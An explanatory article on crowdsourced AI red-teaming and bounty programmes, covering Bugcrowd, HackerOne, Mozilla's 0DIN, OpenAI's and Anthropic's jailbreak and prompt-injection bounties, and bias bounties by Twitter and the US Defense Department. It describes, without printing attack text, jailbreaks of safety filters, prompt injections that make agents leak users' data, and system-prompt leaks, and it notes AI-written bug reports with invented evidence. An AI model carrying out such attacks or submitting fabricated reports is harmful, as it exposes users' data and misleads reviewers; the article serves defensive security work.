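# Bugcrowd, HackerOne and other hosts of crowdsourced AI red-teaming

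## How crowdsourced AI testing works and who runs it

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. In crowdsourced AI red-teaming, a company invites outsiders to test its AI systems this way and report what they find, usually for money. The practice grew out of the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws that meet published rules. Software companies have long used bounties to learn about security holes before criminals exploit them.

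AI developers have extended the arrangement to weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. One is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model give an answer its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on a whole set of forbidden questions. Another weakness is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. Bias bounties pay for evidence that a system treats groups of people unfairly, or for tools that detect this.

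A programme's host is the organisation that runs its sign-up, reporting and payment. Google hosts its own AI bounty. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd and Anthropic uses HackerOne, and both hosts run bounties for customers across many industries. Mozilla's 0DIN, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the contest host Gray Swan work on different terms.

### The path of a report

A programme begins with its scope, the published list of systems and kinds of flaw it will pay for. The lab decides the scope, often with the host's help. According to HackerOne's customer guide, *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, the company sets aside about a week for this and then holds a workshop with the customer's staff. It asks them for their "nightmare scenarios" and turns these into objectives for testers to attempt. For example, a firm that fears its chatbot will show one client's records to another would list that leak as a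 target. It would also list the connected systems that testers may touch and the techniques they must avoid.

The host then finds the testers. A public bounty is open to anyone who accepts the rules, while an invite-only programme admits only people the lab or the host selects. HackerOne picks testers by skill and, if a customer asks, by demographic group or region.

Testers report what they find through forms, which vary widely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, four of them compulsory. Anthropic's on HackerOne has nine to 20, depending on the answers, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Shorter forms bring in more reports but leave more work for whoever reads them. On most forms, testers identify the model only by name, although developers told the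 researchers that they also need its version, how the tester accessed it and the tester's location. A tester might reach Anthropic's Claude, for instance, through a website, a programming interface (API) or another company's product.

The next step is triage, in which someone checks each report for validity, duplicates and severity before the developer acts on it. Bugcrowd's engineers do this for its customers. According to Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023), they confirm that the report is in scope, look for earlier reports of the same flaw and repeat the tester's steps to see whether the flaw appears. They also screen out bugs that have no effect on security.

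The customer makes the final decision on a report. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses*, a help page for customers, defines a "triaged" report as one that an engineer has confirmed as valid and unique. The matching page for testers is more cautious, describing it as a report that may be valid and needs another look. Payment is due when the customer accepts the report as a real problem, so the tester doesn't have to wait for the repair. After the repair, the customer can ask Bugcrowd to test again.

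Triage is the step under most strain. According to *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why bounty programmes reject reports, people still do most of the checking by hand and now spend hours disproving AI-written reports that sound credible but contain invented evidence. In July 2026 the code-sharing site GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of such reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Selecting testers in advance reduces the load but puts unknown testers with good findings at some disadvantage.

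### Why models fit the process badly

An engineer who repeats a tester's steps relies on the software behaving the same way twice. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an attack may work on one run and fail on the next. If a jailbreak succeeds on average once in ten attempts, an engineer who tries it twice has an 81 percent chance of seeing it fail both times, and would need 22 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. The programme therefore needs a rule on how often an attack must succeed. Most software bounties don't need one. The model may also change between the tester's attempt and the engineer's. HackerOne advises customers to keep updates to a minimum during a test and to log what testers do.

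Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix. A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines, but a model's behaviour comes from its training, so there may be no faulty line to rewrite. A filter that blocks one wording of a jailbreak can leave many others working. HackerOne tells customers that many AI safety problems need broader changes, such as retraining the model, "rather than a simple code fix".

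When two testers use quite different prompts to get the same forbidden output, it is unclear whether they have found one flaw or two, which makes duplicates hard to identify. HackerOne deals with this by setting a fixed price for a "flag", a specified harmful output, and paying for each new method of producing it, according to its product page, *H1 AI Red Teaming*. The page's example of a flag is an image containing blood, priced at $250.

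Whether an answer is toxic or biased is more open to dispute than whether a stolen password is a security failure. Security findings can also be hard to classify. In HackerOne's sample price list, an assistant that reveals its hidden system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, counts as a "high" finding worth $5,000. A leak of the model's original prompt that exposes nothing sensitive counts as "low", worth $500. Someone has to decide which category a leak belongs in, and HackerOne assigns an adviser to each project partly to help with such decisions.

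Many vendors leave some kinds of AI flaws out of scope. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. More than a third had no policy, and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. When policies addressed AI, flaws that broke a conventional security goal were in scope 91 percent of the time, prompt injection 71 percent, jailbreaks 27 percent, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) 17 percent.

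Piao and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that AI flaws need no special treatment because only the outcome matters. On this view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database query or a prompt. Judging by the percentages, vendors already seem to think this way, since they most readily accept flaws they can describe as a leak or a break-in. The argument helps much less when a model writes something vile for a user who asked for it, because nothing has leaked and the programme still has to decide whether to pay.

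### Bugcrowd and HackerOne

Customers of Bugcrowd Inc., a San Francisco company, pay for its service and fund the rewards. In April 2024 Bugcrowd launched AI Bias Assessments, the first offering in its AI Safety and Security portfolio (Bugcrowd 2024). These are private projects in which selected testers look for bias in applications built on language models. Testers earn more for showing more serious effects. The company lists several kinds of bias to look for, including over- or under-representation of groups in training data and societal prejudices reflected in the data. It had already tried the approach in work for the US Defense Department.

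Bugcrowd's *AI Safety & Security Solutions* lists the rest of the portfolio, which adapts older products. An AI penetration test is a private, time-limited attack in which a chosen team looks for problems such as prompt injection and poisoned training data. A bug bounty pays for results. A vulnerability disclosure programme gives outsiders a formal channel for reporting flaws and relies on their goodwill. Bugcrowd also added a data bias category to its public severity scale, which it presented as a way to help customers set scope and rewards.

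Bugcrowd still offers all four services on its current page, *AI red teaming for safety & security*. In an updated version of its launch article, Bugcrowd (2024) describes penetration tests that now also cover the documents a model retrieves and the tools it can operate, and says that work can start within 72 hours.

In May 2026, Bugcrowd also began selling AI labs practice environments in which models train on real vulnerable software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026). The technology came from Mayhem Security, an automated-testing firm that Bugcrowd bought in November 2025.

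HackerOne is also a company whose customers pay for the service and the rewards. Its AI red-teaming tests run for 15 or 30 days, with about a week of preparation before and a written report after. Staff advisers help customers plan the test and interpret the results. For a system with some safeguards in place, HackerOne recommends minimum rewards of $200 to $500 for a low-severity report and $3,000 to $5,000 for a critical one. For a system that others have already tested thoroughly, it suggests up to $10,000.

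HackerOne's main selling point is breadth. In *AI Security & Safety*, the company claims to test "models, pipelines, APIs, and deployed environments". Testing beyond the model makes sense because the damage from a prompt injection depends on what the model can reach. A chatbot that can send email or change a database can do more serious harm than the embarrassment a text-only chatbot may cause its owner. HackerOne quotes Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, in support: "not just the model, we red team the whole deployment." This is decent evidence that an important customer wanted such testing, but it comes from HackerOne's own marketing and gives no findings. Bugcrowd now claims much the same reach for its penetration tests, so breadth alone does not distinguish the two companies.

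Bugcrowd and HackerOne both make large claims about their crowds, but few of the numbers measure AI work. In 2024, Bugcrowd announced that customers had found almost 23,000 high-impact vulnerabilities through its platform in the previous year, a total that covers all kinds of software. HackerOne advertises more than a thousand AI-focused testers. When it earlier put the number at over 750, it said that just over 90 of them, or about one in eight, had taken part in its AI red-teaming projects.

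SecurityInformed published HackerOne's early totals, counted from January 2023. Over 200 testers had found over 1,200 AI vulnerabilities and been paid a little more than $230,000. That is roughly $190 a report, near the bottom of what HackerOne now recommends paying for low-severity findings.

In a sales brief, HackerOne calls itself "the only crowdsourced security platform working with foundational models", naming Anthropic and IBM's Granite. But Bugcrowd claims experience with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it hosts OpenAI's bounty, so HackerOne's claim holds only under a narrow reading of "working with".

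### AI as the tester

Bugcrowd and HackerOne sell both tests of AI systems and tests that AI carries out, which are easy to confuse because the wording is similar. In July 2026 Bugcrowd (2026) introduced Savant Pathseeker, a set of AI agents (programs that plan and take steps on their own) that attack a customer's websites and APIs. The agents map the target, try to break in and return evidence of whether they succeeded. A customer can then call in human testers for harder problems. Bugcrowd's description does not mention testing language models for jailbreaks or bias.

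The product left early access later in the year. According to Bugcrowd's *Deeper than a scanner. Broader than a pentest*, it tests only internet-facing systems, not internal networks, mobile apps or source code. Customers pay per test, and each test covers up to five related targets and lasts up to 24 hours. A flaw that an agent finds earns no bounty for a human tester. Bugcrowd said at the launch that it would work with its board of hacker advisers on a way to reward researchers for their contributions, but gave no terms.

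Bugcrowd presents the agents as a complement to its human crowd. Its chief technology officer, Braden Russell, said at the launch that the crowd finds flaws that "automation and AI simply can't find", including previously unknown vulnerabilities. Bugcrowd's own product page is more cautious, listing such flaws as an area where the capabilities of AI testers are "still developing". The company has a commercial interest in promoting human testers, and the record does not support so absolute a claim as Russell's. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes how a tool from the company XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking with 285 reported vulnerabilities.

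HackerOne's red-teaming service now includes AI agents that try prompt injections against the customer's AI system. Human researchers confirm the results.

### The other hosts

0DIN belongs to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and pays testers for flaws in other companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that 0DIN's form accepts reports about any AI system, while the OpenAI and Anthropic forms cover only those companies' products. A shared form is useful because one jailbreak may work on several firms' models, and the finder would otherwise have to report it to each firm.

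Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit, organises public challenges, many of them about bias, with money from sponsors and grants. Gray Swan, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, sells AI security products and runs contests in which testers compete to break models. AI labs and other sponsors provide the prize money.

| Host | Scope | Access | Payer | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
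| Bugcrowd | The customer's AI systems: security flaws and bias | Public or invite-only | The customer | Reward by impact; disclosure programmes rely on goodwill |
| HackerOne | The customer's models and the systems around them | Public bounties; selected testers for AI red-teaming | The customer | Reward by severity, or a fixed sum per flag |
| 0DIN | Flaws in any developer's models | Public | Mozilla | Reward per accepted report |
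| Humane Intelligence | Set for each challenge, often bias | Mostly public | Sponsors and grant-makers | Prizes |
| Gray Swan | Set for each contest, usually attacks on models and agents | Mostly public | AI labs and other sponsors | Prizes |

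## Bounties for security flaws and jailbreaks: OpenAI on Bugcrowd, Anthropic on HackerOne, and Mozilla's 0DIN

OpenAI, Anthropic and Mozilla all pay outsiders who find flaws in AI systems, but they treat jailbreaks differently. OpenAI excludes them from its public bounties. Anthropic pays for them in separate programmes, mostly invite-only, with a narrowly defined goal. Mozilla's 0DIN buys them individually, regardless of which company made the model.

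### OpenAI on Bugcrowd

OpenAI opened a public security bounty on Bugcrowd in April 2023. Rewards ran from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones, according to ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards*. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reported that participants found 14 flaws within the first 24 hours and that the average payout was $1,287.50.

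OpenAI's bounty covered conventional security flaws in ChatGPT, the API and related systems. OpenAI asked testers to send model safety issues through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that such issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI added that investigating them takes extensive specialist research.

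This objection is more about whether jailbreaks can be fixed than about the harm they do, since a lab could pay for many of them without removing the underlying weakness. But a lab can still use the reports to improve the filters around the model. Anthropic centered its jailbreak bounties on testing such filters.

In March 2025 OpenAI raised its top security reward to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. A year later, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, also on Bugcrowd, for some of the problems its security bounty had excluded. It covers cases where an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private data. It also covers other harmful actions by agents, model outputs that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account controls such as bans. The products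 in scope include the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex.

Many of these problems are easier to contain than a jailbreak. If text on a web page can make an agent email someone's files to a stranger, OpenAI can limit the harm by requiring the agent to ask its user before sending anything, even if the text still fools the model.

OpenAI's bounty covers prompt injections and data leaks only if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI's announcement gives no number of attempts, and with only a few, chance can decide whether an attack near the threshold qualifies. In ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 50 percent will fall short of five successes 38 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 30 percent will reach five 15 percent of the time. The rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that could do real damage. If someone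 plants malicious text on a popular page, 10,000 agents read it, and the attack succeeds on one in ten, 1,000 users lose data.

OpenAI's own safety and security teams triage the reports and may move them between the two bounties. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum reward as $7,500. To earn it, researchers must report a severe and consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to reduce it. OpenAI has the final say on amounts.

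General jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. It pays nothing for getting a model to use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI now pays for some safety problems, but it still prefers ones it can fix, which is similar to the explanation it gave in 2023.

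OpenAI had rewarded 409 issues through its security bounty by the time the safety bounty opened, according to the news aggregator Particle News. It rewarded 14 on the first day and averaged about a dozen a month over three years.

OpenAI raised its security rewards again in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Exceptional critical findings can earn a base reward of up to $100,000, the same ceiling as in 2025, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. Rewards below the exceptional level changed more, with the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupling on average.

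OpenAI pays bonuses for well-documented reports and to testers with a good record. It multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report because a reliable demonstration of a flaw helps engineers isolate and fix it. This also gives testers a reason to check AI-written reports before sending them. OpenAI applied the new reward ranges to reports still awaiting a reward, and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days that would have been higher under them.

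The increase applied to the security bounty. Reporting a critical security flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of $30,000, four times the $7,500 maximum that OpenAI set for safety reports in March.

### Anthropic on HackerOne

Anthropic made jailbreaks easier to count by paying for universal ones. By August 2024, it was already running an invite-only bounty on HackerOne for safety problems in its released models. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, published that month, offered selected testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against safeguards Anthropic had not yet released. A new wording that unlocked a single answer would not qualify.

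The safeguards were Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check both what a user asks and what the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company starts with a "constitution", a list of principles that define allowed and forbidden content. The list permits a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. Claude then writes many sample questions and answers of each kind, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the filters on these samples and adds harmless questions so that the filters learn not to block them.

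In the 2024 test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of the filters. To succeed, a tester had to find a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and nobody did. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power, which made it a doubtful candidate for release.

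Anthropic then reworked the system. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the new filters cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They raised refusals of harmless questions by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed by 23.7 percent.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a demo with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did so in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. It called another borderline, partly because the tester had to feed the model parts of an answer. The other two entrants used several jailbreaks each, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid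 the four a total of $55,000.

The demo does not contradict the 2024 result, because the conditions were different. Anthropic had changed the filters since the prototype, cut the number of questions and confined them to one subject. An automated grader also told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have closed gaps as people found them.

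Chance alone could also explain the difference. If testers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 3,000 hours 44 percent of the time. One success is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the 2024 testers could easily have missed an existing weakness.

The grader, a copy of Claude, compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, which would have taken people a very long time. It refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that a rerun would have changed the outcome for 0.26 percent. Anthropic regraded the entries of two people who had stopped one level short.

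The demo cost Anthropic about $162 in prize money per participant, 18 cents per chat and $15 per hour of testing, not counting HackerOne's fee, staff time and computing. Only four entrants won money, an average of $13,750 each. A contest like this is cheap for the lab because the prize fund doesn't have to grow with the number of participants. Some participants started with no prospect of payment, since Anthropic didn't announce the prizes until the third day.

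In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) made a higher offer of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak against updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept this programme invite-only so that it could respond to testers quickly. When the programme ended later that month, participants moved to a successor that tested the filters on the new Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on a later version of the filters and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of improvement, because at the demo's rate, 1,700 hours of testing would find none 63 percent of the time even if the filters had not improved. A better sign of progress is that one change, a filter that reads each answer together with its question, more than halved successful attacks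 in human testing.

By 2026 Anthropic also had a public security bounty on HackerOne, but jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations were out of scope. Under Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026, testers should email reports of such problems to the company. The security bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only once for several flaws with the same cause. A report that leads Anthropic to add a security warning to its documentation may earn $100, at the company's discretion.

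Anthropic opened another channel for jailbreak reports around 1 July 2026, when it made its model Claude Fable 5 available again after the US government lifted export controls. Quartz (2026) reported that the company would use HackerOne to collect jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. The announcement did not give reward amounts.

Anthropic also published a draft scale that rates the severity of these jailbreaks from 0 to 4. An assessor scores how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The sum of the four scores gives a minimum level, which Anthropic may raise but not lower.

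If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets a zero whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before then would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak would score zero now that every scanner detects the flaw. Unlike a count of forbidden answers, this ties severity to actual danger. But it requires the assessor to know what attackers can already do, which changes with every new model.

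### Mozilla's 0DIN

0DIN buys flaws in other companies' products. The Zero Day Initiative has done this for almost any company's software since 2005, before Bugcrowd and HackerOne existed. In its launch announcement for 0DIN, *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, Mozilla argued that AI companies' bounties covered the software around their models but not the models themselves. It conceded that some had run temporary model bounties, but said these helped only the company that ran them. This criticism applied more to OpenAI's bounty at the time than to Anthropic's invite-only program.

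Under the 0DIN terms of 2 October 2026, rewards range from $500 to $15,000. Almost anyone may take part, except people with business ties to Mozilla or the affected company and people under US sanctions. To qualify, a flaw must be new, unreported and present in the latest generation of a widely used model.

0DIN recommends that testers first send a short summary. It replies within three business days with a decision on scope and a likely price, so testers can learn what a finding is worth before they hand over the details. It then aims to check the full report within two weeks and to pay within 30 days of signing a contract with the tester.

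The October terms sort flaws by severity. They differ in places from the price lists 0DIN published earlier in the year in its *Program Scope* documents for models and for applications.

| Flaw | Price list, first half of 2026 | Severity and usual maximum, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a closed model's inner workings | $15,000 | Severe: $15,000 |
| Planting harmful or misleading content in a model's data | $5,000 | High: $5,000 |
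| Escaping the limits on code that a model runs | $2,500 | Medium: $2,500 |
| Jailbreak | $500 to $1,000 | Low to high: $500 to $5,000 |
| Revealing the system prompt | $100 | Low: $500 |
| Making an application leak data | $1,000 to $5,000 | Low to medium: $500 to $2,500 |
| Making an application change data | $2,500 to $7,500 | Medium to high: $2,500 to $5,000 |
| Making an application run commands | $5,000 to $15,000 | High to severe: $5,000 to $15,000 |

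The terms refer testers to the scope pages for current information, so it is unclear which figures take priority. The model list offered $100 for a revealed system prompt but marked this flaw as not applicable for every model it named. Jailbreaks of Claude that concern illegal drugs were also ineligible.

Anthropic offered $25,000 in 2025 for a single jailbreak method that would defeat its strongest filters across a whole subject. 0DIN paid far less per jailbreak, but it accepts much narrower bypasses, and testers don't need an invitation.

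0DIN is more generous than Anthropic to people who report the same flaw. For flaws of medium severity or above, everyone who reports within seven days of the first report shares the reward. Two equally good reports of a $5,000 flaw would earn $2,500 each. If one report is better, both testers receive a share based on the weaker report, and the author of the better one gets extra. For low-severity flaws, the first tester receives the full reward, the second receives half that amount, and the third receives a fifth. This lowers the risk that a tester will work for days on a flaw and earn nothing because someone else reported it an hour earlier.

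After agreeing a contract with the tester, 0DIN tries to contact the affected company and offers it the full report. If the flaw is in an application, a company that responds gets up to 120 days to fix it before 0DIN publishes it. If the company doesn't respond to three attempts over two weeks, 0DIN publishes the flaw within 30 days. 0DIN sets no deadline for flaws in models. It publishes them once it decides that they no longer materially affect mainstream models, and the tester must keep them confidential until then.

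0DIN also turns the reports into products. Figueroa's *ODIN Product Launch* (2025) introduced a feed of newly confirmed attacks and a scanner that runs them against a customer's AI system. Mozilla later made the scanner open source, with 179 community tests and six drawn from the bounty, according to its *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*. Mozilla also sells a managed edition with nearly 500 tests based on findings it has not yet disclosed.

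This business gives 0DIN a reason to keep model flaws secret for longer, because customers pay partly for undisclosed tests and 0DIN alone decides when to publish. Secrecy is also sensible because publishing a jailbreak that still works would give it to anyone who wanted to misuse it. But a fixed deadline like the one for applications would make it easier to trust that 0DIN isn't delaying publication for commercial reasons.

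### One report in three programmes

If a tester finds that text on a web page makes an AI agent send its user's private data to a stranger, the tester's options depend on who makes the agent.

If the agent is OpenAI's Atlas browser and the attack works at least half the time, the report fits the Safety Bug Bounty, which would pay at most $7,500. OpenAI's staff might instead move it to the security bounty, where a critical flaw in a core product can earn a base reward of $30,000. That would be reasonable if the cause were a flaw in ordinary code, such as a faulty permission check that let the agent read data it shouldn't have been able to access.

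If the agent is one of Anthropic's, the universal jailbreak programmes don't apply, because the tester has not made the model give forbidden answers. The public security bounty might apply, because its listed exclusions cover jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations but not prompt injection. It requires a working demonstration.

One case suggests that the pay could be low. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes a prompt injection that made Anthropic's code-review tool leak passwords and access keys. The researcher Aonan Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic rated it critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. The company added a note to its documentation but issued no public advisory, so users of older versions may not have learned of the risk. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid Guan $500 for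 a similar flaw.

The $100 is the same amount Anthropic pays under its 2026 policy for reports that lead to a documentation warning. A tester with a similar finding might therefore be paid $100, however serious the leak. The policy lists no amount for a report that leads Anthropic to fix its own code.

0DIN accepts such reports about agents from several companies, and its application list included Atlas and Perplexity's Comet browser. It has published a similar case, in which text in an email made the French company Mistral's assistant leak data. 0DIN would probably class the tester's report as a data leak, with a usual maximum of $2,500 under the October terms. But under its earlier price list, sending network requests to an attacker's server also counted as running commands, a class worth up to $15,000. An agent that sends data to such a server arguably fits both classes, so the tester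 would have good reason to ask for a price first.

A tester probably can't collect two bounties for the same flaw, because 0DIN accepts only unreported flaws and Anthropic asks testers not to tell third parties about a flaw until it gives written confirmation. For a reliable data leak in Atlas, OpenAI pays up to $7,500, three times 0DIN's usual maximum. If the attack works only a third of the time, it falls short of OpenAI's 50 percent minimum success rate, and 0DIN is the better choice because its terms set no minimum.

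## Bounties for bias: Twitter, the US Defense Department and Humane Intelligence

Anthropic can define a successful jailbreak by listing the questions a tester must get the model to answer, but there is no equivalent list for bias. If a model recommends mostly men for promotion, the tester and the developer may disagree about whether the answer is unfair and how much harm it does.

In their bias bounties, Twitter gave judges a scoring rubric, while the US Defense Department relied on a legal definition. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence often asks entrants to build something whose accuracy it can measure.

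### Twitter's image-cropping contest

From January 2018 Twitter used a saliency model to crop photos for previews. Such a model predicts which part of a picture people will look at first, and Twitter centred the crop near the highest-scoring point. Developers train these models on eye-movement records, often from college students, so a model can reproduce the viewing habits of those viewers.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that Twitter's photo crops favoured his face over a Black colleague's, as Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) recounts. Twitter's researchers then confirmed that the cropping model tended to favour white people over Black people and women over men. In May 2021 the company stopped cropping photos of standard proportions in its mobile app.

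Twitter (2021) gave outsiders the model and code it used to crop images and asked them to find harms its own staff had missed. The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021, and HackerOne handled the entries. Entrants had to explain in writing why a harm mattered and supply code that reproduced it. Twitter announced the winners at the DEF CON hacking conference, in a workshop at the AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists.

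*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes the rubric, in which an entry's starting score depended on the kind of harm. Harms from ordinary photos earned more points than harms that required a doctored image. Stereotyping, denigration and underrepresentation earned more than damage to someone's reputation, finances or mental health. Judges then multiplied the score by factors that included severity, the number of users affected and the strength of the evidence. Entrants also proposed a score for their own work.

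With such a rubric, judges can rank harms without agreeing on exactly where bias begins, but they still have to agree on the weights. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the contest and Twitter's AI ethics team, said in Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) that the team found very little research that itemised such harms and put a value on each.

The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised the criteria but objected to giving extra points for the number of people affected. Its research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock, told Tech Brew that the extra points discouraged work on harms to small groups such as trans people. Twitter wanted to learn what its staff had missed, and a problem confined to a small group is easier to miss. Counting the people affected makes more sense when a company is deciding what to repair first.

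The organisers had less than 48 hours to grade about 32 entries. Some organisers felt strongly about entries that had scored too low to win, so they invented an honourable-mention category on the spot. This suggests the rubric left out something they cared about. Twitter didn't publish the winners' scores, so outsiders can't tell which weights decided the result.

The $7,000 in prizes consisted of $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second, $500 for third, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalizable entries. First prize went to Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss technical university EPFL, who altered pictures of faces and checked which changes raised the model's saliency score. This is better evidence of what causes a higher score than comparing photos of two people, which may also differ in lighting, pose and background. The model favoured faces that looked young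 and slim, with light or warm, smooth skin and stereotypically feminine features, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*.

Twitter described other winning entries in posts that 9to5Mac quoted. The company HALT AI took second place for showing that the model cropped elderly and disabled people out of photos. Third prize went to an entrant who used bilingual memes to show that the model favoured Latin script over Arabic. The most innovative entry showed that the model favoured emoji with lighter skin tones.

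Twitter concluded in *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021) that it couldn't solve problems of algorithmic bias alone. A spokesperson said the company had mostly eliminated the saliency model, according to Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues* (2021). But Twitter had begun to phase the model out before the contest, so little of that change can be attributed to the entries.

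Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch complained that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm while keeping the ones behind its timeline and advertising closed. A model that is being retired is a sensible choice for a first trial because the company has little to lose, but for the same reason the contest is weak evidence that a company would open a system it depends on.

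Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme, but Twitter never held another. Companies had at least one reason to hesitate, since Twitter had volunteered for outside scrutiny and NBC News ran a headline calling its algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic. When Kucenko and colleagues searched in late 2024, they found no company other than Twitter that had held a bias bounty on its own AI tool.

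### The Defense Department's chatbot contest

In July 2023 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sought a contractor to set up bias bounties. The office expected the contractor to equip it to run its own in future, according to Harper (2023), in *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI ‘bias bounty’ programs*. Bugcrowd and the software firm ConductorAI ran the first contest, which opened on 29 January 2024. The department gave 27 February as the closing date, but DefenseScoop reported that the contest's site listed 11 March.

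Members of the US public could enter without coding experience. They used a chat page to give an open-source language model plausible military tasks, and reported answers that favoured or disadvantaged a legally protected group. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) quotes the contest brief, which defined bias as "a disproportionate impact on a certain federally protected class".

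A legal definition gives testers a list of groups, including some they might overlook, such as pregnant women and veterans. It doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to call a chatbot's answer biased. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, describes many arguments over that question in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* (2024).

The first 35 testers to produce five valid findings qualified for a second round and received $250 each. The top three then won $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000. These prizes add up to the full $24,000 pot if all 35 places were filled and the top three received only their main prizes. Hoodlet, who won first prize, submitted 150 reports, which works out at $60 a report.

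Hoodlet found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and often assumed that a superior officer was a man. When asked which companies' proposals should advance, it regularly chose companies whose chief executives were men with Anglo-Saxon names. It tended to pick young men for a medical research project, even though the prompt called for a diverse group.

Bugcrowd's triage staff and ConductorAI rejected some reports because the model had hedged, for example by describing women as "likely" to be caretakers at home. Hoodlet considered that a clear stereotype. The reviewers also rejected findings they had already reproduced, saying only that the client saw no bias in them. In the first round, about a dozen findings lost their accepted status after Hoodlet asked Bugcrowd to correct their priority.

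To strengthen the evidence, Hoodlet recorded the model choosing the same three of five people ten times in a row, and put the odds of this happening by chance below 0.06 percent. The odds are far lower, at one in a billion, because five people can form ten different trios and a model choosing at random would have to repeat its first choice nine times. But the repetition shows only that the choice wasn't random. The model might have picked the three best records, or the first three names on the list.

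A better test is to change only the protected trait and see whether the choice changes. Hoodlet describes moving towards this method during the contest, holding most factors constant while varying one or two. A future programme could require testers to submit matched prompts and report how often the answer changed, and the organisers could set a threshold in advance. This would give both sides a way to check whether a bias exists, though not how serious it is.

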